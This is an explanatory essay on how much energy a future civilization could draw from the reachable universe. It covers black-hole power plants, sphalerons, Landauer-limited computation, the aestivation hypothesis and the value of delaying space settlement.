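Louis Crane proposed artificial black holes as a power source in *Possible Implications of the Quantum Theory of Gravity* (1994), writing that they could convert matter "forever and with perfect efficiency". In a later paper, he and Westmoreland calculated that holes with radii of 1 to 6 × 10^-18 metres would weigh 0.7 million to 4 million tonnes and last from five years to about a thousand. Smaller holes evaporate too quickly for long voyages, and larger ones emit too little power to drive a starship.

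To make such a black hole, a spherical gamma-ray laser would fire inward from all sides, concentrating so much light at the centre that the light collapsed under its own gravity. The laser would need about 10^9 tonnes of active material, in a structure ten times heavier. A perfectly efficient square solar panel, 370 kilometres on a side and a million kilometres from the Sun, would collect enough energy in a year to make one black hole.

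*No black holes from light* (Álvarez-Domínguez, Garay and colleagues, 2024) argues that concentrating light cannot work as a way to make black holes. Above about 10^18 volts per metre, an electric field produces large numbers of electron–positron pairs, which escape at almost the speed of light and carry energy away. According to the paper's calculations, these losses prevent a hole from forming at any radius between 10^-29 and 10^8 metres unless the incoming power is extremely high. Crane and Westmoreland's holes would require about 10^66 watts, whereas the brightest quasars emit 10^41 watts.

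Page (2025) replies in *Light Black Holes from Light* that the result depends on light arriving from many directions. If two flat pulses with opposite polarization meet head-on, their electric fields largely cancel where they overlap, and few pairs escape before the black hole forms. In principle, this could make black holes of almost any mass. Page agrees that no foreseeable human technology could do it, and his exception doesn't apply to the spherical laser, because its light converges from every direction.

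Small black holes may have formed in the first moments of the universe. Ukwatta and colleagues calculate that those with an initial mass of about 5 × 10^11 kilograms should be exploding today, but searches have found no such explosions. A civilization also could not break a small hole off a large one, because black holes cannot split in classical physics.

### Feeding it

A black hole made of light returns at most the energy that went into making it. It becomes a new source of energy only if its owners can feed it ordinary matter, and Crane and Westmoreland acknowledge that nobody knows whether such a small hole can be fed. They suggest using particle beams, a disc of matter close to the hole, or a cluster of holes that would make a larger target. Olson's *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) assumes feeding is possible but notes that the thermodynamic limits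 on it are still unknown.

The outgoing radiation makes it hard for gas to fall in. For a hole of 10^9 kilograms, the Eddington limit is about 6 × 10^9 watts, and the hole emits ten million times as much. Gamma rays push on gas less effectively than ordinary light does, but the difference is too small to close this gap.

A beam might force matter into the hole, but the hole is a tiny target. To deliver 0.66 kilograms per second at nearly the speed of light, the beam would have to be 200 million times as dense as an atomic nucleus where it met the hole. The required density falls roughly as the fourth power of the hole's mass, because a heavier hole is a larger target and needs less fuel. For a hole of 10^11 kilograms, a beam as dense as a nucleus would be enough. By Crane and Westmoreland's formulas, that hole would produce 2 × 10^12 watts, about an eighth of humanity's energy use.

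Dark matter is an attractive fuel because there is more of it than ordinary matter and a black hole can convert any kind of mass. But it is difficult to collect because it barely interacts except through gravity. No net or magnetic field can gather it, and it does not lose energy through friction, so it does not settle into a disc. A 10^9 kilogram black hole drifting through the Milky Way at 220 kilometres per second would absorb about one proton's mass of dark matter every seven billion years.

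Larger black holes capture more dark matter because the capture rate grows with the square of the hole's mass. A solar-mass hole would capture about 30 grams per second, but it would take 10^67 years to evaporate. No published design both collects dark matter in bulk and delivers it to small holes.

### Memory burden

The lifetimes above are correct only if Hawking's formula holds until the hole is almost gone. Since 2018 the physicist Gia Dvali and several colleagues have argued that it fails much earlier. While a black hole is large, it can store an enormous amount of information using almost no energy. As it shrinks, storing the same information takes more energy, which hinders further evaporation. They call this effect memory burden.

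According to *Non-Cold Dark Matter from Memory-Burdened Primordial Black Holes* (2026), the effect should appear by the time the hole has lost half its mass, because its entropy would by then have fallen by 75%. Entropy measures the hole's storage capacity and is proportional to the horizon's area. Once half the mass is gone, the hole either becomes extremely long-lived or decays in some new way, according to *Black Holes beyond General Relativity* (2026).

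The burden could sharply reduce a power plant's output. In some models, the emission rate is divided by the hole's entropy once the burden sets in. For a 10^9 kilogram hole that has lost half its mass, this would reduce the power from about 2 × 10^17 watts to 4 × 10^-17 watts, so the remaining half would in practice never come out.

Ong questions whether the burden builds up by itself. If each emitted particle leaves a tiny random trace in the hole, the traces mostly cancel, and their combined effect for a solar-mass hole is about one part in 10^39. A large effect needs traces that build up systematically, or correlations that last through much of the evaporation. The hole must also retain this record, and the record must affect later emission. Ong cites a model by Tom Banks in which a hole stores information for a long time without its evaporation slowing. The result does not exclude memory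 burden, since the information could date from the hole's formation, but it shows that stored information alone is not enough to slow evaporation.

Feeding a black hole might not restore its power. In one of Ong's simplified models, a hole that evaporates and then regains its original mass is dimmer than it was originally, because the record of its past emission remains. Ong also discusses proposals that merging two burdened holes could reset the effect, so a civilization might be able to restore their power this way.

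### Antimatter and other routes

Mai and Yang (2022), in *Using black holes as rechargeable batteries and nuclear reactors*, propose another use for tiny black holes, which would absorb helium nuclei and emit positrons, converting up to 25% of the nuclei's mass into the positrons' kinetic energy. This process too eliminates baryons, and it would need a supply of small black holes.

Antimatter can release energy without a black hole, but it only stores energy from another source, and making it is very inefficient. Crane (2010), in *Stardrives and Spinoza*, puts the efficiency of present accelerators below one part in ten million, and the most optimistic projections at one in ten thousand. Storage is also dangerous because any contact with the container causes an explosion. Proton-antiproton annihilation produces pions, so neutrinos would also carry off part of the energy.

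Sphaleron processes could in theory convert ordinary matter directly to energy. The standard theory of the weak nuclear force does not conserve baryon number exactly, so three baryons can turn into three antileptons, such as positrons and antineutrinos, and release nearly all of their rest energy. The weak and Higgs fields must first cross an energy barrier of about 9,000 GeV, and the sphaleron is the unstable arrangement of the fields at its top. In cold matter the fields can only tunnel through the barrier, which essentially never happens. Above about 10^15 kelvin, a hundred million times the temperature of the Sun's core, they cross it freely. The universe was that hot for a tiny fraction of a second after the Big Bang. No experiment has observed a sphaleron, and nobody knows how to confine matter at such a temperature.

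## How much energy the reachable universe holds and what it is worth

How much energy these processes could supply depends on how much matter a civilization can reach. Sandberg and colleagues estimated this for probes of several speeds. At 99% of light speed, the reachable region contains:

| Kind of matter | Mass (kg) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Dark matter | 1.92 × 10^52 | 85% |
| Gas between galaxies | 3.19 × 10^51 | 14% |
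| Stars, including dead ones | 1.88 × 10^50 | 0.8% |
| Gas within galaxies | 5.95 × 10^49 | 0.3% |
| Black holes | 5.65 × 10^48 | 0.02% |
| Planets and other solid bodies | 2.68 × 10^47 | 0.001% |
| Total | 2.27 × 10^52 | 100% |

Stars make up less than 1% of the mass, and about 93% of the ordinary (baryonic) matter is gas between the galaxies. At its average density, this gas contains about one hydrogen atom in every four cubic metres, and one kilogram of it fills a cube as wide as the Sun. If probes travelled at only 50% of light speed, the total mass within reach would fall to 6.3 × 10^50 kilograms, a thirty-sixth as much.

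### From kilograms to joules

Multiplying these masses by the efficiencies of the different processes gives the following energies:

| Energy source | Mass (kg) | Share of rest energy | Energy (J) | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlight from the steady phase | 1.9 × 10^50 | 0.068% | 1.1 × 10^64 | |
| Stars fed to black holes at maximal spin | 1.9 × 10^50 | 42% | 7.1 × 10^66 | 620, from efficiency |
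| All baryonic matter, fed in the same way | 3.4 × 10^51 | 42% | 1.3 × 10^68 | 18, from more matter |
| All baryonic matter, converted completely | 3.4 × 10^51 | 100% | 3.1 × 10^68 | 2.4, from efficiency |
| All matter, including dark matter | 2.3 × 10^52 | 100% | 2.0 × 10^69 | 6.6, from more matter |

The last figure is about 180,000 times the first. Better conversion accounts for a factor of 1,500, and counting more matter for a factor of 120. The largest gain comes from feeding stars to black holes instead of collecting their light. This gain is also the most plausible, because stars are compact and the process already occurs in nature. At Thorne's limit of 30%, the stars would still yield 5 × 10^66 joules.

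The later rows rest on more optimistic assumptions. The third assumes that a civilization can gather the thin gas between galaxies. The fourth assumes that it has small black holes it can feed and some way to capture the neutrinos they emit. The fifth also assumes a way to collect dark matter in bulk.

Olson's *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* uses a figure between those in the second and third rows of the table. In this model, civilizations appear at random places and spread outward in spheres, gathering matter and converting it to radiation, perhaps with microscopic black holes. Olson assumes that nearly all dark matter stays out of reach and that civilizations convert 1 to 5% of all matter, which equals 7 to 33% of the baryonic matter. For the region in the table, this comes to between 2 × 10^67 and 10^68 joules. Olson describes the assumed fraction and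 speed of conversion as pure guesses. Under these assumptions, the new radiation would have a small but measurable effect on the expansion of the universe.

*Our Next Billion Years*, an excerpt from Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*, gives much the same percentages for chemical energy, fission, starlight and black hole discs. It ranks a hypothetical "sphaelerizer" above them all, which would heat matter until sphaleron processes converted nearly all of it to energy. As support, Tegmark cites the early universe, where only about a billionth of the matter survived. The comparison is weak because most of that matter disappeared by annihilating with antimatter, which a civilization would not have.

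### What a joule buys

One measure of what this energy could do is how much computation it could power. The Landauer limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy never falls. Resetting a memory bit of unknown value to 0 reduces its possible states from two to one, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2. Something else must therefore gain at least that much entropy. A large body at temperature T does so by absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat.

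At 300 kelvin, one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. At the sky's present temperature of 2.7 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least 2.61 × 10^-23 joules (Gurses 2026, *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*), so one joule can erase at most 3.8 × 10^22 bits.

Bostrom's 2014 estimate of 10^58 lives assumed computers powered by starlight and running at room temperature. Feeding all baryonic matter to black holes would supply about 10,000 times as much energy, which would raise the estimate to 10^62 lives if his other assumptions stayed the same.

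A reversible computer can compute without erasing a bit at every step. It keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs backward to its starting state. In principle, it needs to erase bits only to create blank memory and correct errors. The number of erasures is therefore a poor guide to the total amount of computing, but it still limits that amount because no computer can run forever without errors.

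### The case for waiting

Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilization could gain far more by waiting than by finding better sources of energy. As the universe expands, the cosmic microwave background cools exponentially. In about 1.4 trillion years it will fall below 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin, the temperature of the faint radiation that quantum theory predicts from the cosmic horizon. That temperature stays constant, so the sky will get no colder. One joule could then erase 10^30 times as many bits as it can now. By this reckoning, Earth's rest energy could eventually power more computation than all the matter in the observable universe could today.

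The paper presents this as a possible reason why astronomers have found no aliens. Older civilizations may have claimed their territory and gone dormant until the universe cools. The paper calls this aestivation, the biological term for sleeping through a hot summer.

Their own calculations show that the practical gain would be much smaller, because a working civilization warms itself. A civilization that filled a sphere with a radius of 50 million parsecs, about the size of a supercluster, and used just one watt would stay at 2.8 × 10^-11 kelvin. Using energy more slowly would keep it cooler and allow more erasures in total, but would take longer.

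They consider 10^-8 kelvin a more realistic working temperature. There, a supercluster's baryonic matter would pay for 10^93 erasures, about 3 × 10^8 times as many as at today's sky temperature. Spending it would take 5.7 × 10^44 years, so protons would have to last far longer than the known minimum of 10^34 years. Finishing within 10^33 years would mean running at 7.6 × 10^-6 kelvin, where the gain is about 400,000. (The paper gives 10^80 erasures for this case, but its other figures imply about 10^90.)

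The stored matter must also survive the wait. A 10^30-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years is an average growth of one part in 20 billion a year, so an equal yearly risk of losing everything would cancel the gain. Sandberg told the 80,000 Hours podcast that past civilizations seem to have collapsed at a roughly constant rate, whatever their age. He suggests keeping backup civilizations. Independent backups would help, but the required safety is still far beyond anything in human history.

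### Why a civilization need not stay idle

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that the case for waiting rests on the mistaken assumption that entropy from erased bits must go into the sky. Any system out of equilibrium can also absorb entropy.

Suppose two blocks of metal each take 1,000 joules to warm by one degree, and one is at 400 kelvin and the other at 200. A perfect engine running between them can power a device that erases bits and moves their entropy into the colder block. By the time both blocks reach 300 kelvin, the device has erased about 10^25 bits, regardless of the temperature of the sky.

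The blocks have used up negentropy, which is the gap between a system's entropy and the maximum it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy can erase one bit of memory, now or in a trillion years. The present universe has vast amounts of it, so a civilization can compute now without giving up anything later, provided it keeps its waste heat in matter it controls. If it radiates that heat into today's sky, as an ordinary Dyson sphere would, it gives up a possible later gain.

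According to Bennett and colleagues, waiting helps only once a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it to a single temperature. The remaining heat can then do work only by flowing into something colder, and a colder sky allows more erasures. The number of erasures from a small temperature difference grows with the square of that difference, so a civilization that used each small drop in the sky's temperature as it came, instead of waiting for a larger one, would gain almost nothing. Even then, it could enclose some of the background radiation in an insulated box and use it as a new cold reservoir, for as long as it had matter to build boxes.

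Sandberg confirmed to the critics that they had summarized the original argument fairly, though neither he nor his co-authors endorsed the model the critics built to test it. The critics' objection to staying idle is convincing, but it does not settle how much a colder sky could add at the end. They also point out that a limited region of space may contain too few photon states to absorb entropy without limit, which would undermine both sides' calculations. The factor of 10^30 is therefore best treated as the result of an idealized model.

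A black hole of a billion solar masses has a temperature of 6 × 10^-17 kelvin, already much colder than the background radiation. Sandberg and colleagues mention such holes as possible heat sinks, but using one would require shielding it from that radiation.

### Efficiency and the cost of delay

The amount of energy humanity could eventually use does not affect the ranking of two projects that both raise the chance of obtaining it. If one project raises the probability that humanity survives and spreads through space by 0.01 percentage points and another raises it by 0.02, the second is worth twice as much whether the energy available is 10^64 joules or 10^69. The amount matters when comparing such projects with other goals, such as helping people alive today. But for anyone who counts every future life equally, even Bostrom's lowest estimates are already large enough to favor raising the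 chance of survival.

The efficiency with which a civilization can convert mass to energy affects how much energy a delay wastes. If starlight were the only source of energy, each year of delay would waste about one part in 10 billion of the supply from a star like the Sun. If the civilization can convert the star's mass directly, it loses only the mass that the star radiates as light, about one part in 15 trillion a year.

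The expansion of the universe causes a larger loss. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) puts it at about one part in five billion a year. A simple calculation gives nearly the same result. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) gives the farthest that light leaving today can ever reach as 16.6 billion light years, measured at the universe's present size. Each year of delay shortens this distance by about one light year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the yearly loss is 3 ÷ 16.6 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. That is nearly 3,000 times the share of its mass that the Sun radiates each year. According to Freethink's *94% of the universe's galaxies are permanently beyond our reach*, about 160 billion stars pass out of reach every year.

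In his 2003 paper, Bostrom claimed that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This holds if each year of delay loses less than one part in a billion of the endowment's value. With Ord's figure, the break-even delay is about 50 million years. It is longer if success is far from certain, because one percentage point is then a larger share of the total chance. If humanity had a 50% chance of success, one more point would increase the expected value by 2%, which is worth a delay of 100 million years.

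Waiting can even increase the volume a civilization finally occupies, if it uses the time to build faster probes. In Olson's model, this volume grows with the cube of the civilization's speed. Increasing the speed by 0.1% therefore adds 0.3% to the volume, about as much as a delay of 16 million years would lose.

These comparisons assume that creating additional happy people is good in itself. Bostrom also considers a version of utilitarianism that counts only people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, delay matters much more, because people alive today could benefit from settling space only if the necessary technology arrived before they died. Someone who holds this view must weigh these people's deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe.

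### Whether more energy means more value

The estimates of future lives treat value as proportional to energy, so twice the energy supports twice as many people and is twice as good. This depends on adding up value across lives. Bostrom acknowledges that extra money does little for someone who is already rich, but thinks advanced technology could create new uses for resources, such as much longer lives and greater mental abilities. He also argues that it is enough for a significant part of what is good to add up in this way. For example, if variety also matters, its value may grow more slowly as the population increases, but the value of the lives themselves still adds up.

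Under other assumptions, the physics in the table matters much less. If value grew with the logarithm of energy, measured relative to humanity's present yearly use, the last row would be worth only 12% more than the first. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sandberg mentions more modest ideals, such as a peaceful village where friends play cricket and have tea with the vicar, which would not need the energy of whole galaxies. He also notes that settling many worlds could greatly increase total suffering. For people who give priority to preventing suffering, more energy could make the future worse.

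Energy may not be the scarcest resource. Computers and bodies need ordinary matter, and feeding that matter to black holes for energy uses it up. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a supercluster has enough matter to store about 10^69 bits. They think dark matter might supply energy but could not hold information. Tegmark regards baryonic matter as the main resource for advanced life, and cites a limit by the physicist Seth Lloyd under which a one-kilogram computer can perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Lloyd's limit depends on the energy a computer contains, whereas Landauer's limit depends on the energy it gives off as heat. A civilization that computed reversibly might therefore prefer to keep most of its matter instead of converting it to energy.

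Time is another constraint. Bennett and colleagues explain that a reversible computation produces more entropy the faster each step runs, but errors build up for as long as it lasts. Some intermediate speed therefore uses the least negentropy. A civilization with a deadline, such as proton decay, might have to compute faster than that and accept the waste.

Distance could also reduce what the reachable matter is worth. Olson calculates that if a civilization spreads at nearly the speed of light, signals from settlements in seven-eighths of its final volume can never reach home. At 26% of light speed, the share is one half. These settlements would be worthless to a civilization that cared only about its home galaxy, but Olson compares them to great-great-grandchildren, whom people can value without ever meeting.

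A civilization could try to bring distant matter home, using some of it as fuel. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that 7.7% of the reachable mass could arrive, about 2,700 times as much as a supercluster contains. If gas and dark matter could not fuel the journey, about a hundredth of that amount could arrive.

All the totals assume that no other civilization reaches the resources first. Olson considers collisions with other expanding civilizations possible and perhaps quite likely, depending on how much one trusts arguments that start from humanity's own existence. Sandberg and colleagues expect two mature civilizations to be evenly matched when they meet, because physics would limit both in the same way. They might fight, merge or settle on a border.

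The presence of other civilizations would change the value of human survival as well as how much territory humanity could settle. If another civilization would use the same matter after human extinction, the loss would be only the difference in value between what humanity would have done with that matter and what the other civilization would do with it.

Humanity would also lose more by delaying, because rivals could claim territory in the meantime. Suppose civilizations a billion light years away in every direction were all expanding at nearly the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, each year of delay would move every border half a light year closer to Earth and shrink humanity's share by about one part in 330 million. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would then make up for a delay of about three million years, which is less than Bostrom's figure but far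 longer than any delay people are likely to choose.
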